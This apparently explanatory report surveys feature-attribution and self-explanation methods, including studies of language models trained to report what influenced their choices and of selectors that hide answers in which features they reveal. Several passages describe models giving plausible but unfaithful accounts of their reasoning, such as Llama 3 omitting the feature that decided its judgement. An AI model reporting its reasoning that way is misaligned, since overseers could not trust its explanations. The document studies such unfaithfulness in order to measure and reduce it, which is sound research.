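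*Beyond Additivity* (2025) objects more broadly that researchers apply the Shapley formula mechanically and rarely check its assumption that contributions add up. The least-squares loss can partly check this. For the max function, even the exact scores of 1/2 and 1/2 miss the value of each single feature by 1/2, so the loss can't fall below 1/4. An engineer who sees FastSHAP's loss level off at 1/4 can't tell from the loss alone whether the explainer needs more training or the model isn't additive. To find out, the engineer can compute exact Shapley values for a few inputs. If they give the same loss, the explainer has learned its target, and the remaining loss comes from interactions that one score per feature can't express.

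## Training language models to report what influenced them

A language model can output importance scores as ordinary text, so it doesn't need a separate explainer network. After it chooses between two condos, for example, a user can ask how heavily it weighed size, price and noise, and it will answer with numbers. Those numbers can be plausible without matching what influenced the choice. To check them, researchers have trained models to make decisions whose causes were planted or measured, then compared the models' reports with those causes.

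### Choices with known weights

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, training them further on new examples so that they would make choices for 100 imaginary agents. Each agent always chose between options of one kind, such as condos for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. The options differed in five attributes, and each agent had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The agent preferred the option with the higher weighted total.

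Suppose Macbeth's weight is −60 for floor area and 90 for ceiling height. Condo A has more floor area than condo B, by half the range of possible areas, and a higher ceiling, by a fifth of the range of possible heights. The two are otherwise the same. A's total is 12 lower than B's (−60 × 0.5 + 90 × 0.2 = −12), so Macbeth chooses B.

The models trained on 5,000 such choices, 50 per agent. The examples showed the options and the preferred one but never the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices per agent, and Plunkett and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to them. This estimates how strongly the difference between the options on each attribute,

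dᵢ = (aᵢ − bᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

shifts the odds of choosing the first option. The fitted coefficients are the weights the model actually uses. They had a correlation of .84 with the intended weights for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned most of the preferences but not all of them.

To get the reports, the researchers showed the models more pairs of options and asked for five weights between −100 and 100 instead of a choice. For each agent, they averaged ten reports. The reported weights correlated with the weights the models used to choose at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. Each choice and report took place in a separate conversation, so the models couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices.

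The weights had to be random because language models can predict what people usually like. If Macbeth had preferred large condos with high ceilings, a model could have reported his weights correctly without any access to how it made its choices. With random weights, an agent is as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Typical human preferences could still have influenced the choices after fine-tuning, since the weights the models used didn't exactly match the intended ones. To check, Plunkett and colleagues asked the same questions of the original models, which hadn't been trained on the agents' choices. The original models' reports correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only .10 and −.01, so guessing explains very little of the result.

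### Training on correct reports

In a second round of fine-tuning, the models saw examples of correct reports for half of the agents and were then tested on the other half. The researchers swapped the halves and averaged the results. They also tested the models on 100 new agents whose preferences the models had not been trained on. For these agents, the models chose by their own ideas of what the agent would like, such as what Jean Valjean would want in a cereal.

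| Correlation of reported weights with weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, reports from the original model | .10 | −.01 |
| Trained preferences, before training on reports | .54 | .50 |
| Trained preferences, after training on reports | .74 | .75 |
| Untrained preferences, before training on reports | .46 | .40 |
| Untrained preferences, after training on reports | .71 | .70 |

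The training examples gave the intended weights as the correct answers, but the test compared reports with the measured weights, meaning those the model actually used. Suppose the intended weight for floor area is −60, but GPT-4o still has some of the usual liking for large condos and uses −40. An accurate report would be −40. But common sense can predict the direction of this gap, so training on measured weights could have taught the models to shift their reports towards what people usually like, which would have raised their scores without any gain in self-knowledge. Training on intended weights removes this shortcut. The test has to use measured weights because a report is faithful only if it describes how the model really chooses. A model that reported the intended weights perfectly would therefore score only .84 or .87.

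A correlation of .74 also leaves about 45% of the variance in the weights unexplained, since its square is .55. If the weights in use are spread as widely as the intended ones, guessing 0 for every weight is typically off by about 58 points, and the best predictions from the reports are still off by about 39. Some of this error comes from the measurement, because 50 choices give only rough estimates of five weights. Plunkett and colleagues point out that the highest correlation found for people reporting their own weights is about .80.

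The improvement on untrained preferences is important because most of what people want to know about a model doesn't involve planted preferences. It is also harder to interpret, because untrained preferences don't have randomly assigned weights. Common sense can shape both a model's choices and its reports, so accurate reports could be guesses. The training on reports used random weights, so it can't have taught the models more common sense, but it may have taught them how to use the scale. The prompt asks how heavily the model weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, without explaining what a negative number means. A model that avoids noise might report 80 before training and −80 afterwards, without knowing any more about its choices. The same effect could account for part of the rise from .54 to .74.

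### Reports without introspection

Plunkett and colleagues say that introspection may not explain their results. Fine-tuning the models on the choices may also have taught them to report the right weights without inspecting how they decide. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call the study the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind but agree that a model could be retrieving a stored fact about Macbeth's tastes. They add that an outsider could also estimate the weights by sampling the model's choices, as Plunkett and colleagues did.

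The weights are also global scores, so reporting them correctly doesn't show that a model can explain why it chose a particular condo.

Models will give weights for a single decision when asked. In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026) ask a model with no training for this task to classify a text and to state a probability, the factors behind its decision and a weight for each factor. They then repeatedly change the weights slightly, send them back to the model and ask for a new probability. A linear model fitted to the answers shows how the stated probability varies with the stated weights. This tests consistency, and Chen and colleagues say they don't aim to show that the factors are causally correct. For example, a model that ignored the acting when it first classified a film review could still change its probability after reading that the acting now counts for less.

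### Accurate reports can come late

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on five openly available Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models only on choices. All five learned to choose well, with correlations of about .9 between intended weights and weights in use, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report its new preferences. The reports from the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with the weights in use, and Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain why.

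A better-tuned version of the largest model learned to choose long before it learned to report:

| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | After 1,000 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in use compared with intended weights | .82 | .92 |
| Reported weights compared with weights in use | .25 | .83 |

If training had stopped once the model's choices looked good, its reports would have been nearly useless, because they became accurate only later. This delay doesn't occur in every model. On Google's Gemma-4, accurate reports appeared only in the 31-billion-parameter model, where reports either improved together with the choices or stayed poor throughout.

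Atkinson and colleagues suspect the difference depends on where the network stores a preference. A language model processes text through a sequence of layers, and the layers that put a preference into words may be able to use it only if it is available early enough. In the 14-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers gave much more accurate reports than training all of them. Training only later layers gave reports that were uninformative or worse.

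They also asked whether accurate reports have the same cause as the choices. They trained 32 pairs of small add-ons for the largest model. Both add-ons in a pair had learned the same character's preferences and chose well, but only one reported them accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. Their average similarity was .34 for the accurate add-ons and .08 for the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means identical. Accurate reports therefore tended to rely on the same parts of the network as the choices. This is some evidence that the reports don't come from a separate stored description of the preferences, though a choice and a report could both draw on one stored fact. The two groups' similarity scores also overlap, so a low score is weak evidence that a particular model's reports are wrong.

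A report can also be correct without depending on what it describes, a problem called causal bypass. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) addresses it in models trained to report internal signals, such as the activation of a single neuron. Changing those signals artificially during training made the reports more accurate, especially on unfamiliar data. The improvement carried over to new positions in the text but not to neurons or layers left out of training.

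### Predicting the effect of a hint

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to give local scores. As in CXPlain, the training targets came from measuring the effect of removing a feature. Each input was a multiple-choice exam question followed by a hint with a random letter, such as "The answer is B". They ran a model on each question with and without the hint. They then gave a copy of the model the question with the hint, and trained it to predict whether removing the hint would change the original model's answer and what that answer would be without it.

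If the model answers B with the hint and C without it, the correct report is that removing the hint would change the answer to C. If the model answers B both times, the correct report is that the answer would remain B.

The table gives results, in percent, on 1,395 test questions. An exact match requires both parts of the report to be right. The next column scores only the prediction of change or no change, using an F1 measure that weights both outcomes equally. The last column scores only the predicted answer.

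| Model explained | Model giving the report | Exact match | Change or no change | Answer without hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9 | 44.4 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 63.8 | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 56.7 | 71.3 | 67.8 |
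| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 8.1 | 33.4 | 15.5 |

Training made a large difference. Untrained Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although removing the hint changed its answer on two-thirds of the test questions. (Its exact-match score of 8.9 looks too low. A model that nearly always predicts no change should be exactly right on most of the remaining third.)

Like other scores based on removing one feature, these reports could miss a hint that appeared twice, since removing either copy might change nothing.

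### Does a model explain itself best?

Li and colleagues propose a privileged access hypothesis: a model can be trained to explain its own computations more accurately than another model can be trained to explain them. Their results support it. Qwen's exact-match score when explaining itself is 25 points higher than Llama's when explaining Qwen. Llama also explains itself better than Qwen explains Llama, but only by 7 points, and by 3 points on whether the hint matters.

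The advantage may come mainly from Qwen's ability to reproduce its own answers, and have little to do with knowing how the hint works. Because the hinted letter is random, it should match Qwen's own answer about a quarter of the time, and in those cases removing the hint changes nothing. In the Qwen test, the answer stayed the same in 33% of cases, so Qwen resisted a hint it disagreed with in only about 8%. A model could be right about 92% of the time by working out Qwen's answer without the hint and assuming that Qwen always follows the hint. Qwen can do this better than Llama because the answers, including the mistakes, are its own. Singh and colleagues discuss this strategy, called self-simulation, in connection with an earlier study where models predicted properties of their own outputs. They accept it as privileged access but not as introspection in the strong sense, which would require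 the model to represent its own internal states as such.

Li and colleagues also trained models to describe what directions in a model's internal activations stand for. Singh and colleagues think the architecture gives a model an advantage at describing itself in this task, since it already works with its own internal representations and another model has to learn to translate them. The results fit this explanation. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, described Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as that model did itself. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse, but it closed most of the gap on some measures when its training started from a ready-made translation between the two models' activations.

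Other evidence is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced models' explanations with explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful for predicting their behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. Matching the answers removes one advantage of self-simulation, though two models that agree on one question may still disagree on a related one. By contrast, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment by Song and colleagues on sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models' temperatures.

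Song and colleagues also propose a stricter standard, under which a self-report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of compute or less. The hint experiment would have trouble meeting this standard. Deleting the hint and running the model again takes about as much compute as asking the model, and it directly shows whether the hint changed the answer, so it is a better test for anyone who suspects a particular hint.

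### When training changes the model

The hint experiment keeps the model being explained fixed and further trains only the copy that gives the reports, so "explaining itself" means that a trained copy explains the original. But training on reports can also change how the copy answers questions. Its reports may then be wrong about the copy, which is the model people are using, even if they are right about the original.

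Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied this problem. They added a penalty that keeps the model's answers close to the original ones:

loss = error in the reports + λ · KL(original answers, current answers)

KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty reduces the change in behaviour but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the original model answers A with a hint and B without it, so the training label is "would change to B", but after training the model answers B in both cases. A model that merely imitates its labels would still report a change, even though removing the hint no longer changes its answer.

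With the penalty, the reports mostly followed the new behaviour, even though every label described the old one. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the trained model's reports matched its current behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements of stories from Reddit, and 63% on decisions to refuse a request. Without the penalty, the reports described the original model better than the current one. On the hint questions, even a λ of about 0.005 was enough to make the reports follow the current behaviour.

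Guo and colleagues found a possible mechanism by altering the model's internal activations. Alterations that shifted the answer also shifted the report, with a correlation of .89 between the two effects, compared with .53 for the model trained without the penalty. They suggest that reports follow behaviour as long as the labels remain mostly right about the current model, although one of their experiments, which varied the learning rate, is evidence against this as a full explanation. The penalty is an easy precaution, but the final test should still compare the reports with the trained model's own answers, by measuring again after training how removing the hint changes them.

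### Causes nobody planted

A planted hint is a known feature with one possible effect, and a model that learns to report it may not get better at reporting other influences. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hase and Potts in which a training method produced an improvement of 35 percentage points on questions with hints but only 2 points on a more general set of benchmark questions.

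Karvonen and colleagues looked for causes in real conversations instead. In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a random-number function. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the researchers renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently caused it. An automated investigator ran thousands of such experiments, measuring how often a behaviour occurred before and after an edit to the prompt. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed that rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was at most 15 points.

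Karvonen and colleagues then showed models their own conversations and trained them to predict whether a given edit would change their behavior. The models improved on new investigations and on prompts from a different source. They also got better at predicting the effect of removing a hint, even though their training included no planted hints. The researchers don't claim that the models did this through introspection or privileged access. The models may instead have learned how language models in general respond to edits.

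These questions all name the suspected cause, so the model only has to judge whether it matters. A report would be more useful if it named a cause the reader hadn't thought of. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write such open-ended explanations, but the results were weaker and mixed.

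## How a selector can hide the answer in its choice

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani and colleagues trained L2X, the selector with a fixed budget, on MNIST, a standard dataset of 784-pixel images that each show one of ten handwritten digits. L2X revealed only one pixel per image, yet its predictor identified the right digit 96.0% of the time, nearly as often as a network given whole images (97.8%). The researchers then gave the same pixels to a judge model, a separate network trained on randomly masked images. The judge was right 11.4% of the time, barely better than guessing.

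A selector can encode a digit in the position of a single pixel, even though the pixel's value can't identify the digit. The selector receives the whole image, so it could classify the digit, then reveal one of the first 78 pixels for a 0, one of the next 78 for a 1, and so on. The predictor only has to learn which positions go with which digit. The choice of one pixel from 784 can carry log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits of information, more than the log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten digits.

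The selector and predictor can learn this code without anyone designing it, because they train together and any link between masks and labels that raises the probability of the correct label improves their shared objective. The predictor only needs to be able to tell which feature the selector revealed. It can do this from the placeholders for hidden features and, in INVASE, also from the mask, which it receives as an extra input.

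### One feature is enough to signal the class

Jethani and colleagues prove that the joint objective favors such codes. They assume that the features determine the label without noise and that there are at least as many features as classes. The best selector under the joint objective then shows at most one feature per input.

The proof gives each class its own mask showing at most one feature. With d features, there are enough of these masks for every class, since d masks show exactly one feature and one shows none. The selector works out the class and outputs the matching mask, and the predictor learns which class each mask stands for. The log-probability of the correct label is then 0, the highest possible value, and the penalty is at most λ. A mask with two features has a penalty of 2λ and can't improve on perfect prediction, so it scores worse even if those two features are the real reason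 for the label.

Real labels are usually noisy, but a mask can encode a probability as easily as a class, and a further lemma covers this case. In a table with 20 columns and a yes-or-no outcome, 21 masks show at most one column, enough to signal a risk in steps of 5 percentage points, and 211 masks show at most two, enough for steps of about half a point. The predictor can read the risk from the mask without using the values in any of those columns.

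These results describe the best solution to the joint objective, which training may not find. On MNIST, INVASE chose mostly the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation with so many features. They also built a jointly trained selector, BASE-X, which revealed few or no pixels for some digits, such as 1 and 7. Even an empty mask can help encode the predicted class. Training a joint selector better may therefore improve accuracy but worsen the explanations.

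### Leaving out the feature that decides

A selector can also show features that matter and still hide something important. For example, when patients arrive at a hospital with chest pain, the best guide to their risk of dying may be a heart scan if their troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. Jethani and colleagues call troponin a control-flow feature here because the label depends on different features at different troponin levels.

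A jointly trained selector can read the troponin value and reveal only the relevant image. The predictor can still infer from the type of image whether troponin was abnormal, but a doctor who looks at the explanation will not learn that troponin affected the prediction.

The second lemma generalises this example by treating the rule behind the labels as a tree. Control-flow features determine which branch to follow, and each branch ends in a set of features that determines the label. If no two branches end in the same set, the set the selector reveals also identifies the branch. Revealing the control-flow feature as well would increase the penalty by λ without giving the predictor any new information.

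The proof compares only two options, including the control-flow feature in the mask and leaving it out. Some other way of encoding the answer may score better than both, and it could use any feature as its signal, including the control-flow feature. The lemma therefore shows that the joint objective penalises an accurate list of the relevant features, but not that a control-flow feature will never appear in a mask.

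### A definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues give a definition that covers both problems. Let x_S be the values of the features in a set S, and let E_S equal 1 when the selector reveals exactly that set. The selector encodes if, for some selections that it makes with more than zero probability,

P(y | x_S, E_S = 1) ≠ P(y | x_S)

The right side is the label's distribution given only the values. The left side is its distribution given the values and the selector's choice to reveal them. If the two differ, the choice itself carries information about the label.

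Their main example has three bits, a, b and c, each an independent fair coin flip. If c = 1, the label y matches a 90% of the time, and if c = 0, it matches b 90% of the time. The selector reveals only a when c = 1 and only b when c = 0. The table shows the probability that y = 1 given different information.

| What one knows | Probability that y = 1 |
|---|---|
| c = 1 | 0.5 |
| a = 1 | 0.7 |
| a = 1, and the selector revealed a | 0.9 |
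| a = 1, and the selector revealed b instead | 0.5 |
| a = 1 and c = 1 | 0.9 |

Given only that a = 1, the probability that y = 1 is 0.7, because y follows a only half the time. In that half, y is 1 with probability 0.9. In the other half, y follows b, which is equally likely to be 1 or 0, so the average is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. Knowing that the selector revealed a is equivalent to knowing that c = 1, which raises the probability to 0.9, even though the explanation doesn't include c.

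Puli and colleagues also show that encoding requires two things. The revealed values must not determine whether the selector would choose this set, and knowing the choice must change the probability of the label. A selector that reveals a and c when c = 1, and b and c when c = 0, fails the first condition because the value of c determines the choice. A selector that picks between a and b according to an irrelevant random feature meets the first condition but fails the second. When a selector doesn't encode, the revealed values contain everything we can learn about the label from the explanation. Puli and colleagues call this property "what you see is what you get".

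### Position, prediction and control flow

The one-pixel code is an example of position-based encoding, where the locations of the revealed features carry the information and their values can be irrelevant. Puli and colleagues also imagine a selector that distinguishes pneumonia from a common cold. It reveals the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it isn't. The diagnosis can be inferred from which feature is revealed, even though neither feature is relevant to it.

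In prediction-based encoding, the selector predicts the answer and then reveals a feature whose value happens to suggest the same answer. In one of the paper's examples, a film review begins "My day was terrible" and goes on to call the film not great. The selector uses the second part to predict that the review is negative, but reveals only the word "terrible", which describes the day. In other reviews, the word in that position describes the film, so "terrible" is some evidence of a negative review. Because the selector reveals the word only when the review is negative, the word becomes far stronger evidence.

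The troponin and three-bit examples show control-flow encoding, which Puli and colleagues call marginal encoding. The revealed features affect the label, but the selector hides the feature that made them relevant.

Position-based encoding is the easiest type to spot, since a highlighted background pixel or a patient's hair colour is obviously irrelevant. The other two types produce plausible explanations. A reader who saw "terrible" highlighted in a negative review, or a heart scan highlighted for a patient with heart disease, would have no reason to suspect encoding.

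### Training the predictor on random masks

A predictor can learn a code only if it trains on masks that depend on the label. Jethani and colleagues therefore train the predictor on random masks. Their method, REAL-X, has a separate objective for each network:

predictor: maximise E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_r [ log p(y | x ⊙ r) ]

selector: maximise E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_{m∼q(m|x)} [ log p(y | x ⊙ m) − λ|m| ]

The random mask r reveals each feature with probability ½, whatever the input. The selector's objective is the same as in joint training, but that objective no longer updates the predictor. If the selector starts revealing a pixel in the top row for every 0, the predictor won't learn the connection, because in its own training that pixel is revealed equally often for every digit.

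With enough data and a flexible enough network, the predictor's objective is highest when p(y | x ⊙ r) equals the true distribution of the label given the revealed values, for every subset of features. The judge model, which Jethani and colleagues call EVAL-X, trains on the same objective. It can score the masks of any selector because it wasn't used to make them.

Like INVASE, REAL-X trains its selector with a score-function gradient. It uses a softened version of the mask as a baseline to reduce the noise in that gradient. The predictor can be trained alongside the selector or before it, and the researchers found that both schedules performed similarly.

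The table shows the MNIST results. BASE-X uses the same gradient method and penalty as REAL-X but trains its two networks jointly.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the judge model |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The most informative comparison is between BASE-X and REAL-X, which differ in how they train the predictor. The judge's accuracy rises from 56.9% with BASE-X to 86.7% with REAL-X. REAL-X also selected pixels along the digit's strokes or in regions that help tell digits apart.

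L2X's result depends partly on how Jethani and colleagues chose its budget. They tried budgets between 1 and 200 pixels and kept the smallest one with accuracy within 5% of the full network's. Choosing the smallest budget keeps explanations short, but with joint training it also favours encoding, because a code needs fewer features than real evidence does.

REAL-X's own predictor was seven points more accurate than the judge on the same masks. Both networks trained on random masks, so they should agree if both have learned the true probabilities. One likely reason they don't is that the selector learned to exploit its predictor's mistakes. Puli and colleagues construct an extreme case in which two features are pure noise, but a badly trained predictor always answers "1" when it sees only the first and "0" when it sees only the second. A selector can then get a perfect score by revealing whichever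 one produces the right answer. So a selector can still find a code by accident, even though random masks prevent the predictor from learning one from it.

A judge can be wrong too, especially about very small masks. A random mask on MNIST reveals 392 pixels on average and almost never fewer than 340, so the judge had practically no training on single pixels, and its 11.4% is an extrapolation. A perfect judge might do somewhat better, but the value of one pixel is usually consistent with several digits.

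On smaller problems, researchers can check the judge directly by training a separate network for each feature subset. Jethani and colleagues did this for all 2,048 subsets on three synthetic datasets with 11 features each. They compared these networks with the judge by AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The judge's AUROC values were too low by up to 0.027 on one dataset and by no more than 0.005 on the other two. On the first dataset, the error was large enough to reverse the order of INVASE and L2X, which were nearly tied.

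The researchers also tested the methods on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. With their own predictors, L2X and BASE-X were right about 75% and 74% of the time. With the judge, accuracy for L2X, INVASE and BASE-X fell to between 52% and 54%, close to chance. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the revealed regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, and the next best was 2.29. These rankings are evidence that REAL-X's explanations are plausible, but the judge's results are better evidence against the other three methods.

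### Encoding when features are expensive

REAL-X does not remove every reason to encode, as the three-bit example shows. The table gives the average log-probability of the correct label for three ways of selecting features, before the penalty and assuming perfectly trained predictors. The "likely label" is the value that y takes 90% of the time for the given input.

| Selection | Features shown on average | Jointly trained predictor | Predictor trained on random masks |
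|---|---|---|---|
| a and c if c = 1, b and c if c = 0 | 2 | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | 1 | −0.325 | −0.441 |
| c if the likely label is 1, nothing if it is 0 | 0.5 | −0.325 | −0.693 |

With joint training, all three selections predict equally well, so the penalty determines which one wins. The winner is the pure code in the last row, which uses the control-flow feature as its signal. With a predictor trained on random masks, the pure code is no better than showing nothing. The selection in the second row also encodes the answer, but it keeps much of its value because a and b predict the label to some extent.

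Adding c to the second selection raises the log-probability by 0.116 and the penalty by λ. The honest selection in the first row therefore scores highest under REAL-X's objective if λ is below 0.116. If λ is between 0.116 and 0.252, revealing a or b without c scores highest, and above 0.252, revealing nothing does. A limit of one feature has the same effect as a high penalty.

Puli and colleagues found this when they limited REAL-X to one feature on two simulated problems, one of them the three-bit example with two irrelevant bits added. On at least 80% of the inputs, REAL-X's choice matched the control-flow encoding in the second row of the table. Puli and colleagues searched directly for the selection with the best score, so training difficulties can't explain this result.

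They also made images out of four patches. One patch was a plain colour that determined whether the upper or lower of two animal pictures supplied the label, "dog" or "cat". When they limited REAL-X to one patch, it selected the picture that supplied the label and hid the colour in every image in the dataset.

Puli and colleagues prove that a selection can't encode if it gets the highest score any selection could get from a perfect judge. But in these experiments, one feature was not enough to reach that score. A designer who uses REAL-X should therefore try a lower penalty or a larger budget and see which features appear. If troponin is selected only when two features are allowed, it probably influenced the one-feature explanations too.

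### Choosing without looking at hidden features

A stricter approach restricts what the selector can see. In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) derive a condition that rules out encoding entirely. The probability of choosing a mask must depend only on the values of the features it reveals. If changing a hidden feature would change that probability, the mask carries information about the hidden feature.

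They illustrate the problem with two independent bits whose sum is the label:

| Input | Revealed | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | first bit is 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | second bit is 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | second bit is 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | nothing | 0 |

Predicting a sum perfectly should require both bits. This selector reveals only three of the eight values in the table, yet each masked input comes from exactly one original input, so the predictor can recover both bits and the label.

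Oosterhuis and colleagues call information about the label in a mask "label leakage" (encoding, in this report) and information about hidden features "feature leakage". Their condition forbids both, so it is stricter than the definition by Puli and colleagues. For example, a selector that uses a hidden, irrelevant feature to choose between two others doesn't encode the label, but its choice leaks information about the irrelevant feature. Even a natural-looking mask can violate the condition. If a selector tends to reveal the inked pixels of a digit, a pixel that it leaves out is more likely to be blank.

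One test of existing methods used a problem with ten binary features and compared each method with a close approximation of the best accuracy possible without leakage for a given number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet (a single network that both selects features and predicts) all exceeded this limit, which is possible only with leakage. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, although the label depends on all ten. The test shows that these methods can leak, but it doesn't measure how much they leak on real data. The networks trained on all 1,024 possible inputs, which made it easy to learn to encode the label in the choice of features without any risk of overfitting.

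Their method, SUWR, starts with every feature hidden and reveals them in steps. At each step, it uses only the values already revealed to decide whether to stop and what to reveal next. It can't hide a feature again, so the final mask can't depend on anything that remains hidden. In the three-bit example, the best strategy is to reveal c first and then a or b, depending on the value of c, which gives the honest explanation.

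The drawback is that the selector has to make its first choice before seeing any feature values. It must therefore reveal the same feature for every input, or draw one at random with the same probabilities. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that if every combination of feature values can occur, a selector that never leaks can't adapt its one-feature explanations to the input at all. Picking the single most important feature of each input therefore requires a choice that depends on hidden values.

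SUWR also has to run its selector once per step, which is slow when it reveals few features at a time. On MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images, it was more accurate than REAL-X for the same number of revealed pixels or patches. It recognised one pair of trousers from two small patches, and a bag from three patches on its edges and an empty one above it. The predictor had only these patches to use, even though an empty patch seems a strange reason to classify something as a bag.

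### Encoding in text

Researchers who extract rationales from text noticed a related problem years earlier and called it degeneration. The selector reveals meaningless patterns, such as the full stop in the earlier example of a positive review, and the predictor learns to classify them. In the experiment from *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* where the selector had no incentive to predict well, it kept about 10% of each beer review, and the predictor reached about 95% accuracy. A network trained on full reviews was only about 58% accurate on the same words, so the words contained little sentiment.

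This experiment is weaker evidence of encoding than the MNIST result because the predictor did not generalise well to reviews outside its training data. If the selector's choices followed a consistent code, the predictor should have been able to read it in new reviews too, so much of the 95% may reflect memorised examples. L2X got its 96.0% on test images.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* also proposes a fix that doesn't need random masks. It adds a third network, the attacker, which picks words from a review to push the predictor towards the wrong label. If the predictor treats full stops as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can easily find full stops in negative reviews, but it will have more trouble finding real praise there. The predictor then trains to give every class the same probability for the attacker's words, which teaches it to ignore full stops. Mixed reviews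 could cause problems, because the attacker may find real praise in a review that is negative overall.

Encoding doesn't require joint training, or any training to produce explanations. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model, to judge film reviews and name the words behind its judgement. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, then ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the two. The ending is a control-flow feature because it determines which adjective applies to the film.

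In one review, the day was "resplendent" and the film was "hollow". Llama 3 named only "hollow" when the review ended normally, and only "resplendent" when it ended with the instruction to swap the adjectives. On more than 70% of the data the researchers analysed, Llama 3 named the adjective that applied to the film but not the ending, even though it must have used the ending to choose the adjective.

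Llama 3 was prompted to include all the words it had looked at, but also to use as few words as possible. The paper presents the result as encoding in spite of the first instruction, but the second, like a penalty on features, favours leaving out the ending. The experiment therefore shows that a language model's list of reasons can encode, but not how often it would if the model were prompted only to be complete.

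### Label leakage

A selector that encodes the answer in its choice can only pass on information from the input, because it receives nothing else. But an explanation made with access to the correct label can contain information that isn't in the input. Jethani and colleagues call this label leakage in *Don't be fooled*. It affects methods that compute a separate set of scores for each class, including SHAP and FastSHAP, when someone uses them to explain the correct class.

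One example is a hospital note that says the patient "denies chest pain". Based on the full note, the patient has a 55% probability of returning to hospital. The word "denies" lowers that probability, so it gets a low score in an explanation of why the patient returned. A reader who sees only the top-scoring words sees "chest pain" without "denies", so the probability appears to be 80%.

If the patient didn't return, an explanation of that outcome would instead leave out the evidence for returning. Suppose this also raises the apparent probability of not returning to 80%. The top-scoring words then give 80% to whatever happened, while the full note gives 55% or 45%. Part of the note seems to predict better than the whole note because the person who made the explanation chose the words knowing the outcome. Jethani and colleagues prove that this can happen when a method sees the correct label.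 They also prove that without the label, no method can beat the full input on average, assuming the probabilities are correct.

Explaining the class that the model predicts stops the correct label from leaking, but the explanations can still be overconfident. The model predicts a return for every patient with a 55% chance of returning, and the explanation makes a return look 80% likely. This is badly misleading for the 45% who don't return. A doctor who reads only the highlighted parts of a note may also miss evidence that would have changed the treatment.

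Jethani and colleagues designed FastSHAP-KL to avoid this. Along with SHAP-KL, a version without an explainer network, it computes Shapley values from the following value for a set of features S:

v(S) = −KL( p(y | x), p(y | x_S) )

The highest possible value is 0. In the example, words that leave the probability at 55% have a value of 0, and words that raise it to 80% have a value of about −0.16. A method that explains only the predicted class would score the second set higher. With this v, the word "denies" can get a high score for keeping the probability at 55%.

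The tests used heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes. On all three datasets, many class-specific methods that were given the correct label picked subsets of features that looked more predictive than the full set. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL mostly didn't. These two methods can't leak the label, so where their subsets slightly exceeded the full set, the cause had to be errors in the judge model. The class-specific methods exceeded the full set by more, which suggests that most of their excess came from leakage.

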